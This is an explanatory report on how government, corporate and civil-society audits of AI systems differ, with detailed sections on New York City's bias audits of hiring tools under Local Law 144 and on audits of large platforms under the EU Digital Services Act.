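# How government, corporate risk-management and civil-society AI audits differ in their objectives and methods

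## What an AI audit is and what the three kinds are for

An AI audit is an assessment of an AI system, or of the organisation behind it, by people who did not build it. Governments use audits to find out whether companies obey the law, companies use them to control their own risks, and journalists, academics and non-profit groups use them to learn how a system affects people. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) surveyed all of this work in *AI auditing*, including 341 academic studies, and defined an audit broadly enough to cover it, as an independent assessment of an identified target against "articulated expectations", with the stated or implied aim of accountability.

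In that definition, independence means that the auditors work apart from the engineers who built the system, although both may have the same employer. The target must be specific, preferably a system in use. If the product is closed, auditors can test a substitute, as auditors of the exam-monitoring product Proctorio did when they tested its underlying open-source software. Birhane and colleagues left out papers on fairness in the abstract because such work is not meant to inform a judgement about a particular product.

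Some writers define audits more narrowly. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) notes that investigations by non-profits, journalists and academics do not conventionally count as audits. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) proposes audits in which the auditor has formal access and reaches a definite outcome, such as pass or fail. By that standard, the news organisation ProPublica's 2016 investigation of COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants for risk, was not an audit, although Birhane and colleagues treat it as the model for the field. A pass or fail gives people something to act on, but the narrower definition would exclude most of what outsiders have found.

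According to the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, there is no settled understanding of what an algorithmic audit is, and lawmakers who write "audit" may mean anything from a self-assessment to a rigorous independent review. Using the word this loosely makes audit washing possible, which means using a weak or narrow audit to make a system look more trustworthy than the evidence allows.

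Part of the confusion arises because AI auditing has inherited the aims of two older practices, financial auditing and social-science field experiments. Mökander (2023), in *Auditing of AI*, traces modern financial auditing to 1844, when the British Parliament began to require company directors to give investors audited accounts. Social scientists use "audit" to mean a field experiment, often one meant to expose discrimination. In a well-known example, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements with invented résumés under different names, and white-sounding names drew 50% more callbacks than black-sounding ones. Mökander observes that professional firms audit to provide reassurance, while activist researchers audit to expose injustice and provoke a reaction.

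### The four stages

Birhane and colleagues describe four stages of an audit, though not every audit includes all of them. Suppose the auditors are examining software that ranks job applicants. They begin by discovering harms, which means deciding which system to examine, who it might harm and how. They may do this in response to applicants' complaints or on their own initiative. They then choose standards, which can be as vague as a list of ethical principles or as exact as the four-fifths rule. Under this US rule of thumb, a group's selection rate is a sign of possible discrimination if it is below 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate.

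Next, the auditors analyse performance using statistics, interviews, document review or a mixture. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) distinguishes evaluation, which measures or describes the properties of a system or organisation, from verification, which checks whether a particular claim is true. An audit may combine both. Finally, the auditors communicate the results to the company, a regulator or the public. Academics put most of their effort into the analysis, but Birhane and colleagues concluded that the choice of target, harms and goals is more likely to determine whether an audit has any effect.

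### What each kind is for

*The algorithm audit* (Brown, Davidovic and Hasan, 2021) names three uses for an ethical audit of an algorithm. Regulators can check the algorithm against legal standards, vendors and buyers can control their ethical and reputational risks, and other stakeholders can make informed choices about voting, investing or which companies to deal with. These uses roughly correspond to compliance audits, risk-management audits and civil-society audits.

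In a compliance audit, the criterion (the rule the auditor judges the evidence against) comes from a law or regulation. Lawmakers or a regulator ask for the audit, and either a public body does it or the law requires the auditee, the organisation being audited, to hire someone. The audit protects the people the law protects, such as job applicants under New York City's hiring law. Mökander adds that governments also have their own interest, because their legitimacy depends partly on coping with the problems AI creates. A system that meets the legal requirement passes, even if it does harm that the law doesn't mention. The regulator reads the result, and so does the public where the law requires publication.

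A risk-management audit judges an organisation against its own risk limits and controls, usually drawn from a published framework. A control is a measure meant to prevent, detect or limit a risk, such as a required human review. The company passes if the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains with the controls in place, is one it has agreed to accept. Managers request the audit, are its main readers and rarely publish it. The audit's first purpose is to protect the company, whose interest often coincides with the public's. Mökander retells the case of a woman who could not find work because a vetting system had merged her record with that of someone who shared her name and postcode. A correct result would have helped the employer too. But the two interests can also conflict. Clearview AI built its facial-recognition product on billions of images taken from social media without users'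 consent. People objected to the product's purpose and method, not to a malfunction, so an audit that tested only whether the software worked would have missed their objection.

A civil-society audit assesses an AI system by its effects on people and society. Usually nobody in authority has asked for it. The auditors choose a target because of tips, complaints or the concerns of the people they represent, whose interests they aim to protect. There is no agreed pass mark, so they have to justify their standard as well as their findings. Most of these audits look for harm, but *Impact Matters!* (2026) sets out a method based on positive objectives for society. It presents this method as complementing legal audits and, in some respects, going beyond what the law requires. The readers of civil-society audits are the public, courts, lawmakers and, often unwillingly, the auditee.

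| Kind | Objective | Criterion | Auditor | Access | Usual methods | Output | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance audit | Establish whether the auditee obeys the law | Law or regulation | Public body, or private auditor required by law | Often backed by legal powers | Document review, interviews, testing, statistics | Finding of compliance or breach | Fines, orders to change |
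| Risk-management audit | Keep risk within accepted limits | The organisation's own limits and controls | In-house or commissioned | Granted by the auditee, often wide | Tests of controls, document review, staff interviews | Report to managers, often confidential | Repairs, new controls, delayed release |
| Civil-society audit | Find out whom the system harms or helps | Effect on people and society | Non-profit, journalists or academics, usually outside | Outputs, public records, donated data | Repeated queries, data collection, interviews | Public report or article | Publicity, lawsuits, political pressure |

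### Who carries it out

An in-house auditor is an employee of the auditee, a commissioned auditor is a firm the auditee hires, and an outside auditor has no contract with the auditee. Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*, call their audits first-, second- and third-party audits. But *Outsider Oversight* reports a convention in which an independent firm engaged specifically for the audit can be a "third party". Birhane and colleagues call anyone with a contract "internal", so an accountancy firm on a one-month engagement counts as an internal auditor. In the sections that follow, such a firm is a commissioned auditor.

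A contract usually gives the auditor access to staff, documents and code. It also gives the auditor a client to please, so Hartmann and colleagues see a risk of audit washing. Pymetrics, which makes hiring software, paid for an audit by academics at Northeastern University through a grant of $104,465. The researchers had editorial freedom but had to take negative findings to the company first, as Nandi (2025) recounts in *Audits as Instruments of Principled AI Governance*. HireVue, another maker of hiring software, hired the consultancy ORCAA, put the report under a non-disclosure agreement and used a partial quotation to suggest that the audit had cleared its products of bias. Outside auditors can set their own scope and publish what they like, but they have poor access to information and are exposed to retaliation, and companies can ignore them.

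### Outputs and processes

Mökander distinguishes narrow audits, which test what a system produces for different inputs, from broad ones, which examine how the organisation builds and manages its systems. In a narrow audit of hiring software, the auditor might submit matched applications and compare the scores. In a broad audit, the auditor would ask how the company assembled its training data, tested the software and trained its staff, and who monitors the software in use. Outsiders can often do a narrow audit without permission. A broad audit is better at finding out why something went wrong, but it normally needs the organisation's cooperation.

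An audit of outcomes alone or procedures alone can mislead. *The argument for holistic AI audits*, an article from a vendor of such audits, describes an employer whose software favours some groups and who then adjusts the scores until they look balanced. An auditor who sees only the outcomes will find nothing wrong, though changing scores on the basis of protected characteristics is illegal under US federal law. An auditor who examines only procedures may approve well-meant safeguards that do not work. The vendor has an interest in selling both kinds of audit, but the example is sound regardless.

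An audit's scope also matters, because a correct finding about one product may still give a false picture of the company, which may run other versions with fewer restrictions. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls this an abstraction error and argues for judging the company as a whole.

### What the auditor can see

Black-box access means that the auditor can send inputs to a system and see its outputs, but not its code, data or internal workings. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes three other kinds of access. Grey-box access lets the auditor see some of the internal workings, such as the probabilities from which a language model picks its next word. White-box access lets the auditor inspect the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, and train the model further to check for hidden harmful abilities. Outside-the-box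 access covers training data, source code, documentation and the developer's own test results. Even an auditor with full access to the weights needs outside-the-box access to trace a bias back to the data that caused it.

The case for black-box auditing is that it places little burden on the auditee and works on any kind of model. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum an auditor should have, since it yields concrete evidence about the very system under audit. The paper goes too far in calling the results guaranteed to reflect how the system behaves in practice. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer who knows the tests can adjust the answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Even without such tampering, there are far too many possible inputs to try, so the auditor sees only the failures that the chosen queries bring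 out. A discriminatory pattern found this way is still good evidence of discrimination, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence that the system doesn't discriminate.

### Before and after release

Auditors can examine a system before release, during a limited trial or once it is in wide use. Early audits can prevent harm, but auditors have to guess how people will use the system. In later audits, they can study actual use and its effects, but some harm may already have occurred. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) notes that the EU's AI Act calls for assessing high-risk systems before they go on sale and monitoring them afterwards.

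Outside auditors mostly have to wait until a system is released, because they have nothing to test before then. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) lists audits they can do after release, covering whether the system still performs as intended, the infrastructure around it, how people act on its outputs, safety and security, legal compliance, and large-scale effects on society that may take years to show. Audit findings can become outdated even if the model stays the same, because a company can change a filter or connect a new tool.

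### How sure the auditor is

Assurance is the degree of confidence that an auditor's conclusion is meant to give. Accountants recognise two main grades, reasonable and limited. ICAEW's *Limited assurance vs reasonable assurance*, guidance from a British accountancy body, explains the difference by how the auditor words the result. For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to state a positive opinion, for instance that the company's claim is "reasonably stated". For limited assurance, the auditor does fewer or different tests, or takes smaller samples, and reports only that "nothing came to our attention" to suggest a material error. A hurried reader could easily mistake the second statement for the first. Neither grade amounts to certainty. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which sets rules for platform audits, defines reasonable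 assurance as "high but not absolute".

The same assurance terms can mean different things. Britain's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, rates an organisation's compliance as high, reasonable, limited or very limited assurance, whereas accountants use "limited" to describe how much checking the auditor did. Many civil-society reports give neither kind of grade, so readers have to judge the evidence for themselves.

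### Cases that cross the labels

AI audits do not divide neatly into compliance audits by governments, risk-management audits by companies and other audits by non-profits. The EU's Digital Services Act requires large online platforms to undergo independent audits every year, and the European Commission defines the auditing organisation as one that the platform has contracted. The DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) reports that EY audited Facebook, Instagram and YouTube in the first round, while KPMG audited TikTok. Both are private accountancy firms, and the platforms they audited paid them to do compliance audits that the law requires.

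The non-profit BSR (Business for Social Responsibility) carries out assessments for companies. Birhane and colleagues record that it assessed a celebrity-recognition system for Google and Facebook's human-rights impact in Myanmar for Facebook, and BSR's *Responsible Technology* page offers companies risk assessments of their products. Auditors can also have ties to companies that don't involve payment. METR, a group that tests advanced AI models, is funded by donations but receives access to models and free use of them from the companies whose systems it studies. Law firms in this field also represent different interests. Luminos.Law advises corporate clients on compliance, while the non-profit firm Foxglove brings cases for content moderators and warehouse workers.

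It is safer to sort audits by criterion first and by auditor second, because the criterion determines what a pass means, whoever does the audit. The auditor's position affects how far to trust the finding. Sorted this way, EY's audit of YouTube is a compliance audit and BSR's study of Facebook in Myanmar is a civil-society audit, although both auditors were commissioned. If Facebook had asked BSR only whether Facebook's staff followed the company's own risk controls, the result would have been a risk-management audit, despite BSR's charitable status.

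## Carrying out an audit the law requires: hiring tools in New York City

In July 2023 New York City became the first place in the world to require independent bias audits of commercial hiring software. *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) bars employers and employment agencies from screening candidates with an automated tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The law places no obligations on the vendor that built the tool, although the vendor often holds the data. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) wrote the detailed rules and enforces them.

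An employer must have certain ratios calculated and publish them, but the law sets no passing score, so the employer can keep using the tool whatever the results. Other laws against discrimination still apply, and the city's Commission on Human Rights enforces the local ones.

### Deciding whether the tool is covered

An auditor must first establish whether the law applies to the tool. It applies only if the tool produces a simple output, such as a score, a ranking or a recommendation, and a computer at least partly determines which inputs matter and how much. Software that only transcribes interviews is exempt. A scorecard whose weights a person set by hand is also exempt, even if that person chose the weights to discriminate.

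The output must also "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the rules, this happens if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way. Suppose two employers buy the same résumé-scoring tool and also consider a work sample and an interview. The first gives the score 40% of the weight and the other two criteria 30% each, so it needs an audit. The second gives the score 30% and the other two 35% each, so it doesn't need one, and a job applicant can't tell the two employers apart.

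Companies that make and use these tools fought for this test. For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 17 people who worked with the law and analysed the 46 public comments on the last draft of the rules. Vendors and hiring platforms complained that the law was too broad. Civil-society groups, which included some of the researchers, wanted the "substantially assist" test removed because employers could use it to declare themselves exempt. The test stayed. Interviewees who knew how the law was drafted said AI vendors and large employers had lobbied to weaken the definition.

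The industry did not get everything it wanted in the drafting. According to the City of New York, the second draft changed the definition of a covered tool "to ensure greater focus", but the final rules widened the definition of machine learning. The city also kept the requirement for an independent auditor, although one platform had proposed letting an internal team do the audit.

To count as independent, an auditor must not have helped build, distribute or use the tool, and must not be employed by the employer or vendor or have a financial interest in either. The employer may still pay for the audit. Some early audits did not meet this standard because employers gave the work to another of their own departments and called it independent.

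### Choosing the data

The auditor should normally use historical data, which means records of real candidates whom the tool has assessed. The auditor may use test data, meaning any other data, only if there are too few historical records for a statistically significant audit. The summary must then explain why the auditor used test data and where it came from.

Employers can also pool their records for an audit. An employer that has never used the tool may rely on an audit of other employers' data, but one that already uses it must contribute its own records to do so. Pooling helps when a single employer has few applicants, but it can hide the tool's effect at any one company. Employers set different cut-offs for the same score, so a tool might have little effect on the balance of candidates at one firm and a large effect at another.

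Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, in *Auditing the Audits* (2025), examined the audits that employers, vendors and auditors had published under the law. Of these audits, 75% used historical data and 16% used test data; the researchers could not tell which kind the other 9% used. They often could not tell how much of a pooled dataset came from the employer that had posted the audit. One audit used randomly generated scores as test data, which favour no group and so reveal nothing about how the tool treats anyone. In another, the test data gave every group the same selection rate.

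Getting real data can be difficult too. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that vendors resisted handing it over, citing trade secrets and non-disclosure agreements. One auditor said the city gave so little guidance on sampling that someone acting in bad faith could easily pick rows "that would give stellar results". Some auditors inferred applicants' race or sex from their names, although the rules forbid this. A client with no records of sex assumed that half its applicants were women because half the country's population is female.

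The rules also leave unclear what must be audited. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that an auditor could examine the tool alone, the whole hiring decision or some part of it. The choice can change the result. For example, if a tool ranks candidates and recruiters mostly contact the people on the first page, small differences in score near the bottom of that page matter a great deal, and an auditor who looks only at the scores may miss their effect.

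### Calculating the impact ratio

For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate by dividing the number who advance by the number who applied. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and the women's impact ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. The group with the highest rate, here the men, always has an impact ratio of 1.

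The women's ratio is exactly at the threshold set by the four-fifths rule. US federal agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), generally treat anything lower as evidence of adverse impact, a difference in outcomes that can be unlawful even if nobody intended it. An employer with a lower ratio may be able to justify its selection method, and one with a higher ratio can still lose a discrimination case. Local Law 144 does not mention the rule, but auditors told Groves and colleagues that their clients expected them to address it.

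The auditor does the calculation three times, once for sex, once for race and ethnicity, and once for the two combined. The combined calculation can show differences that don't appear in the other two. In a sample audit in New York City's rules, the ratio for women is 0.979 and the lowest ratio for any racial group is 0.84, but the ratio for Native American women is 0.789.

That figure is based on 17 women, seven of whom advanced. If one more had advanced, the ratio would have been 0.90. Because ratios for such small groups are unstable, an auditor may leave out the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and these 17 women are about 0.7% of the sample. The auditor must still give a reason and publish the group's numbers and selection rate, so a reader can work out the missing ratio. In the audits that Gerchick and colleagues studied, the ratios left out were often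 those of Native Americans and Pacific Islanders.

Small groups also cause problems when they do best, because every other group is compared with whichever group happens to do best. An auditor learns which group that is only after seeing the results. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that traditional analyses choose the protected group in advance, and that the city's method undermines the statistical test.

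Many tools give candidates a score and leave the employer to decide who advances. The auditor finds the median score of all applicants and calculates the share of each group that scored above it, which the rules call the scoring rate. A group's impact ratio is its scoring rate divided by the highest group's scoring rate. A second example in the city's rules is a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". Three-quarters of Hispanic men scored above the median but only a quarter of Asian women did, so the women's impact ratio is 0.33. Local Law 144 would allow the employer to keep using the tool after publishing that ratio.

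The median is a poor stand-in for the cut-off in a real hiring decision. If 100 men and 100 women take a test and 50 of each score above the median, the impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and 16 of them are men, women advance at a quarter of the men's rate. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors report disparities across the whole range of scores, including at the cut-offs employers use.

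### Applicants of unknown sex or race

Many applicants do not state their sex or race. The auditor must report how many there are but leaves them out of the calculation. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much difference they could make. For any group, let *s* be the number known to have been selected, *n* the number known to have applied, and *x* the number of applicants whose group is unknown. The group's selection rate then lies in this range:

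*s* ÷ (*n* + *x*) ≤ selection rate ≤ (*s* + *x*) ÷ (*n* + *x*)

Dividing both ends of the range by the selection rate of the most selected group gives bounds on the impact ratio. The formula assumes that all the unknown applicants belong to the group in question and that the other groups' rates stay as reported. The lower end assumes that none of the unknown applicants advanced, and the upper end assumes that all did.

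Suppose that 20 more people of unknown sex applied in the earlier example, and that all of them could be women:

| Case | Women who applied | Women who advanced | Women's selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known applicants only | 100 | 40 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 20 more women, none advanced | 120 | 40 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 20 more women, all advanced | 120 | 60 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The reported ratio of 0.8 is therefore compatible with anything from a marked disadvantage to perfect equality. These bounds are not absolute limits, since the ratio would fall slightly below the lower one, to 0.664, if five of the 20 missing people were men who advanced and 15 were women who did not. Gerchick and colleagues call their bounds "demonstrative" and accept that the missing people are unlikely to all come from one group.

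An auditor could often narrow the range, because the tool has assessed the unknown applicants too. If the auditor reported that nine of the 20 had advanced, and the men's rate stayed at 0.5, the women's ratio would lie between 0.72 and 0.90. The law doesn't require auditors to publish how many unknown applicants advanced, but Gerchick and colleagues think it should.

### What the published audits contain

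There is no public register of these audits, so from July 2023 the researchers searched employers' careers pages, job advertisements and privacy policies, auditing firms' websites, and general search engines. Finding one audit on an auditor's website sometimes led them to several more. The work took hundreds of hours. Some employers replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address, so the team began saving permanent copies.

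By early November 2024 they had 44 reports containing 116 audits, counting each combination of a tool and a job as a separate audit. The reports came from 31 organisations and covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. An industry survey found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, though the law would not cover all such software.

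In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All of these low ratios appeared when auditors divided applicants by race, or by race and sex together, and none when they compared men with women overall. A full audit can contain 23 ratios, many of them for very small groups, and one low ratio is enough to put an audit in the 53%, so this figure does not mean that half the tools discriminate.

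The gaps in the data are at least as worrying as the low ratios, because they often leave it unclear whether a ratio that looks acceptable really is. In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was missing, and in several, far more applicants had missing information than not. When the researchers applied their bounds, they found that 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. If the unknown applicants had the same mix of sexes and races as the known ones, the share would fall to 28%. The bounds rest on a deliberately extreme assumption, but based on earlier work on demographic data, the researchers thought the same-mix assumption was unlikely to hold either.

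Some companies nevertheless made strong claims about their results. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version of the audit apparently omitted the number of applicants in each group. Another audit, based entirely on test data, showed all its results on a dashboard in green, which meant "clear".

### Employers that publish nothing

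The published audits may also be an unusually favourable sample. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in the autumn of 2023, spending up to half an hour on each, as a determined job seeker might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants that an automated tool would assess them. Of the 267 employers with jobs open in New York, 14 had posted an audit.

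The evidence does not show that almost every employer was breaking the law. An employer with no audit on its website may use no automated tool, or may have decided that its tool is outside the law's definition. It may not have heard of the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may have sent its notices by email, put the audit somewhere hard to find, or commissioned an audit and decided not to publish it. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but cannot tell how many of the others are doing anything wrong. When they contacted employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them.

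Some evidence suggests that employers withhold bad results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8, but auditors told the same researchers that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that threshold. Several auditors also said they had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the study began, though it may have stopped using the tool.

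An employer could have a rational motive for this. The city can fine it up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for later ones, with each day of unlawful use counting separately. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year. But a published ratio of 0.6 might help the EEOC or a rejected applicant bring a much more expensive case. The researchers could not prove that employers were reasoning this way, but employers have reason to, because the law requires publication without setting a minimum ratio. In 2024 the researchers proposed setting a minimum and extending the law to any tool that scores or ranks applicants, however the employer says it uses the result.

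The law was also meant to help job seekers directly. Employers must notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using a tool, and must tell them how to request an alternative process. But the rules do not require employers to offer one, so some law firms overstate the provision when they call it a right to opt out. A candidate who dislikes the audit results may have no choice but to apply elsewhere.

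Some employers have changed their practices because of the law. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using automated tools for jobs in New York. An auditor told Groves and colleagues that the audits had made clients write down how their systems worked and think about who was responsible for them.

### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published an audit of the DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's briefing for companies, the comptroller called the enforcement system "ineffective". The DCWP had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, but the comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations.

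The 17 problems the comptroller counted were only potential ones, and a company could have more than one, so the count does not establish that 17 companies broke the law. But a few borderline cases cannot explain such a large difference. The DCWP had its own investigation workbook and could consult technical experts in another city office, but it used neither when deciding whether companies had complied.

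The DCWP mostly waited for complaints, and few arrived. When the comptroller's staff called the city's 311 helpline to complain about hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt recount in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the helpline told one caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. Even a perfect helpline would have been of limited use, because applicants who never learn that a tool rejected them don't know to complain.

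The comptroller concluded that the law allows the DCWP to enforce it proactively and that the department had rarely tried to. Wright and colleagues had written in 2024 that the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. The 32 companies came from lists that researchers at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled, so the official review depended on outsiders having found the audits first.

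In its reply, the DCWP said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it lacked the resources to do much beyond answering complaints. It accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, consult the technical experts, check whether employers renewed their audits each year, and use interviews and demonstrations of the tools. It declined to study why there were so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them, and it did not agree to fully investigate all the possible violations the comptroller had identified. The promised changes should improve the review of audits that employers publish, but they do little about employers that publish nothing. Timko and Schmidt expect stricter enforcement, as does DLA Piper, but both sources have services to sell to worried employers, and Timko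 and Schmidt's firm, DCI Consulting, carries out these audits.

### The case for fixed criteria

Some auditors who apply the law have tried to fill the gaps in it. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* proposes a "criterion audit", in which the auditor checks evidence against a published list of criteria and decides whether the employer or vendor has met each one. The employer or vendor can do the statistical analysis itself. The auditor then reviews the documents, asks for more where necessary, and verifies them, for example by watching someone repeat a calculation. Finally, the auditor publishes a decision on each criterion and an overall result.

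The list for Local Law 144 has three parts. The first covers the impact ratios. The auditee must define the tool, describe the dataset, justify what it counts as a favourable outcome and test whether differences between groups are statistically significant. The second covers whether somebody in the organisation is responsible for the risk of bias and has enough power to change the product. The third requires a risk assessment, which might reveal problems the ratios miss, such as recruiters who never look past the first page of results. The law explicitly requires only the ratios.

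The argument for this method is that an impact ratio depends on a series of choices, and an auditor who must judge each one against the same public list has less freedom to overlook a convenient choice. Readers can see what the auditor checked and compare one audit with another. An organisation with dozens or hundreds of algorithms can also have them all audited by the same procedure.

None of the framework's main criteria sets a minimum impact ratio, so a tool could pass even if one group does much worse than another. The auditor certifies that the organisation has done a proper analysis and has someone managing the risk. That is useful to know, but an applicant who sees the word "passed" will probably take it to mean that the tool is fair. Gerchick and colleagues found that one auditor had issued passes even where demographic data was missing for the vast majority of applicants, and they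 found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

Another weakness, noted in the framework, is that employers can shop around for the auditor most likely to approve their tool, so an auditing firm that holds itself to stricter standards than the law demands may lose business. Fixed criteria help only if every auditor has to use them. Gerchick and colleagues also want each audit to reach a clear conclusion, as long as it follows clear guidelines published alongside it.

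### Reading a published bias audit

Someone who finds one of these summaries on an employer's website can check a good deal without any statistical training.

- Look at the date. The employer may not use the tool if the latest audit is more than a year old. A new audit may also reuse old data, as some of the 2024 audits appear to have done, so check the period that the data covers.
- Find out whose applicants the figures describe. If the data is pooled, the employer's own share may be tiny. If it is test data, the summary should explain how the auditor produced it.
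- See whether the audit names the tool, its version and the job. Gerchick and colleagues could not identify the job in 62% of audits. In 86% they could not find the date when the employer first used the tool, which the law requires it to publish.
- Check what "selected" means. It is normally good news for the applicant, but for a plagiarism detector in the sample it was bad news, and a high selection rate then counts against a group. For a scoring tool, ask whether the employer's real cut-off is anywhere near the median.
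- Recalculate a few of the numbers. Some tables gave selection rates that did not match the applicant counts printed beside them. An impact ratio above 1 means that the auditor did not compare everyone with the most selected group, as the rules require, and 54% of audits had at least one.
- Compare the number of applicants of unknown sex or race with the number in each group, and apply the bounds. If the unknown applicants outnumber a group several times over, its impact ratio says very little.
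- Look for groups with no ratio, and work it out from the selection rates if the summary gives them.
- Be wary of any claim that the audit shows the tool to be free of bias. The required calculations cover only sex, race and ethnicity, so a tool that rejects every applicant over 55, or everyone with a speech impairment, could have perfect ratios.

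## Auditing large online platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires a much broader audit than New York's hiring law. The requirement applies to online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated as very large. The yearly audit covers a company's obligations under the Act. Some are simple, such as giving users a way to contact the company. Others concern the algorithms that decide what people see. The most ambitious require the company to find and reduce the "systemic risks" its service creates, such as the spread of illegal content and threats to elections or children.

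The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, an article in Compact by staff of the accountancy firm KPMG. The Commission treats the audits as one source of evidence and makes its own legal findings.

### From hiring the auditor to answering the report

Under Article 37 of the Act, the platform chooses and pays the auditor. The European Commission's detailed rules require the platform to check, before signing a contract, that the auditor is independent. It must look for conflicts of interest, such as earlier work advising the platform on the Act, building its software or running a single test of its content moderation. A firm that audits the company's accounts is still eligible. Several firms can pool their expertise on an audit, but each must be independent. The contract must appear as an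 annex to the audit report.

Before the audit begins, the platform describes its controls for each obligation and hands over the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance. It must also give the auditor access to the data, staff, premises and computer systems the audit requires.

The auditor then estimates the risk of reaching a wrong conclusion about each obligation. That risk depends on how likely a breach is given the nature of the service, whether the platform's controls would catch it, and whether the auditor might miss it. On a video app popular with children, for example, the auditor needs especially strong evidence about child protection.

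Next, the auditor sets a criterion for each obligation and a materiality threshold, which is the amount of error that would change the conclusion. Suppose a platform must handle complaints in a "timely" way and defines this as within 72 hours. The auditor might adopt that definition and allow up to 5% of replies to be late. In a sample of 400 complaints, the platform would pass with 12 late replies (3%) but fail with 40 (10%). The auditor must justify the sample, and the platform may not interfere in choosing it.

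For every obligation, the auditor has to test the platform's controls and analyse records or other information for signs of non-compliance. The auditor has to run direct tests of compliance, including experiments on algorithms, only if they have reasonable doubts or consider the tests necessary, which leaves a great deal to their judgement.

The auditor reaches a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" on each obligation. "Positive with comments" means that the platform complied, but the auditor recommends improvements or has remarks about the platform's benchmarks. Each conclusion needs reasonable assurance, and an auditor who cannot reach that level must explain why. The auditor also gives an overall opinion, which is negative if any of these conclusions is negative.

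The platform replies in an audit implementation report, which describes what it will do about the auditor's recommendations or why it rejects them. X (2025), formerly Twitter, replied in September 2025 to an audit report dated the first of that month. Platforms must publish their audit reports three months after the audit ends, according to a summary on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database.

### Auditing a duty that has no threshold

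Article 34 of the DSA requires platforms to identify, analyse and assess systemic risks, and Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks. Neither article specifies how much election disinformation is too much, or how far a measure must reduce it. Nor does either article give auditors a set calculation, such as the ratio that auditors in New York use.

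The Commission's rules require auditors to assess partly whether the platform followed a sensible process and partly whether it found the right risks and did enough about them. For example, auditors must examine how the platform estimated the probability and severity of each risk, whether it tested its assumptions with the people most affected, and how it dealt with the risk before and after introducing a measure.

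In practice, auditors have mostly examined platforms' risk-assessment process. In *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, John Albert reviewed all 19 reports from the first round, published in late 2024, and found that auditors checked whether platforms had documented their risk assessments and linked each risk to a mitigation measure. Platforms must also assess the risks of a new feature before launch if it is likely to have a "critical impact". The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer policies on when to do this. They did not suggest that any particular feature should have been assessed, which would have required them to judge what counts as critical.

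The second-round results, reported in KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026), illustrate the difference between checking paperwork and judging risk. KPMG sells these audits and has an interest in showing that they work, but anyone can check its figures against the published reports.

| Obligation, 2025 audits | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
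|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the risk assessment's supporting documents, Article 34(3) | 87% | 9% | 4% | 0% |
| Identify and assess systemic risks, Article 34(1) | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Assess what influences those risks, Article 34(2) | 41% | 36% | 5% | 18% |
| Reduce the risks, Article 35(1) | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |

Auditors have also left much of the interpretation of the law to the companies they audit. In his review for the DSA Observatory, Daniel Holznagel found that EY had copied the text of the Act into its Facebook report as the criteria, adding "management's definition" where Facebook had one. EY's contract ruled out opinions on legal interpretation. The Act requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post clearly illegal content, and Facebook's definition starts at seven infringements in a year, which lead to a 24-hour block. An auditor can confirm that Facebook follows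 this rule without assessing whether the threshold of seven is too high.

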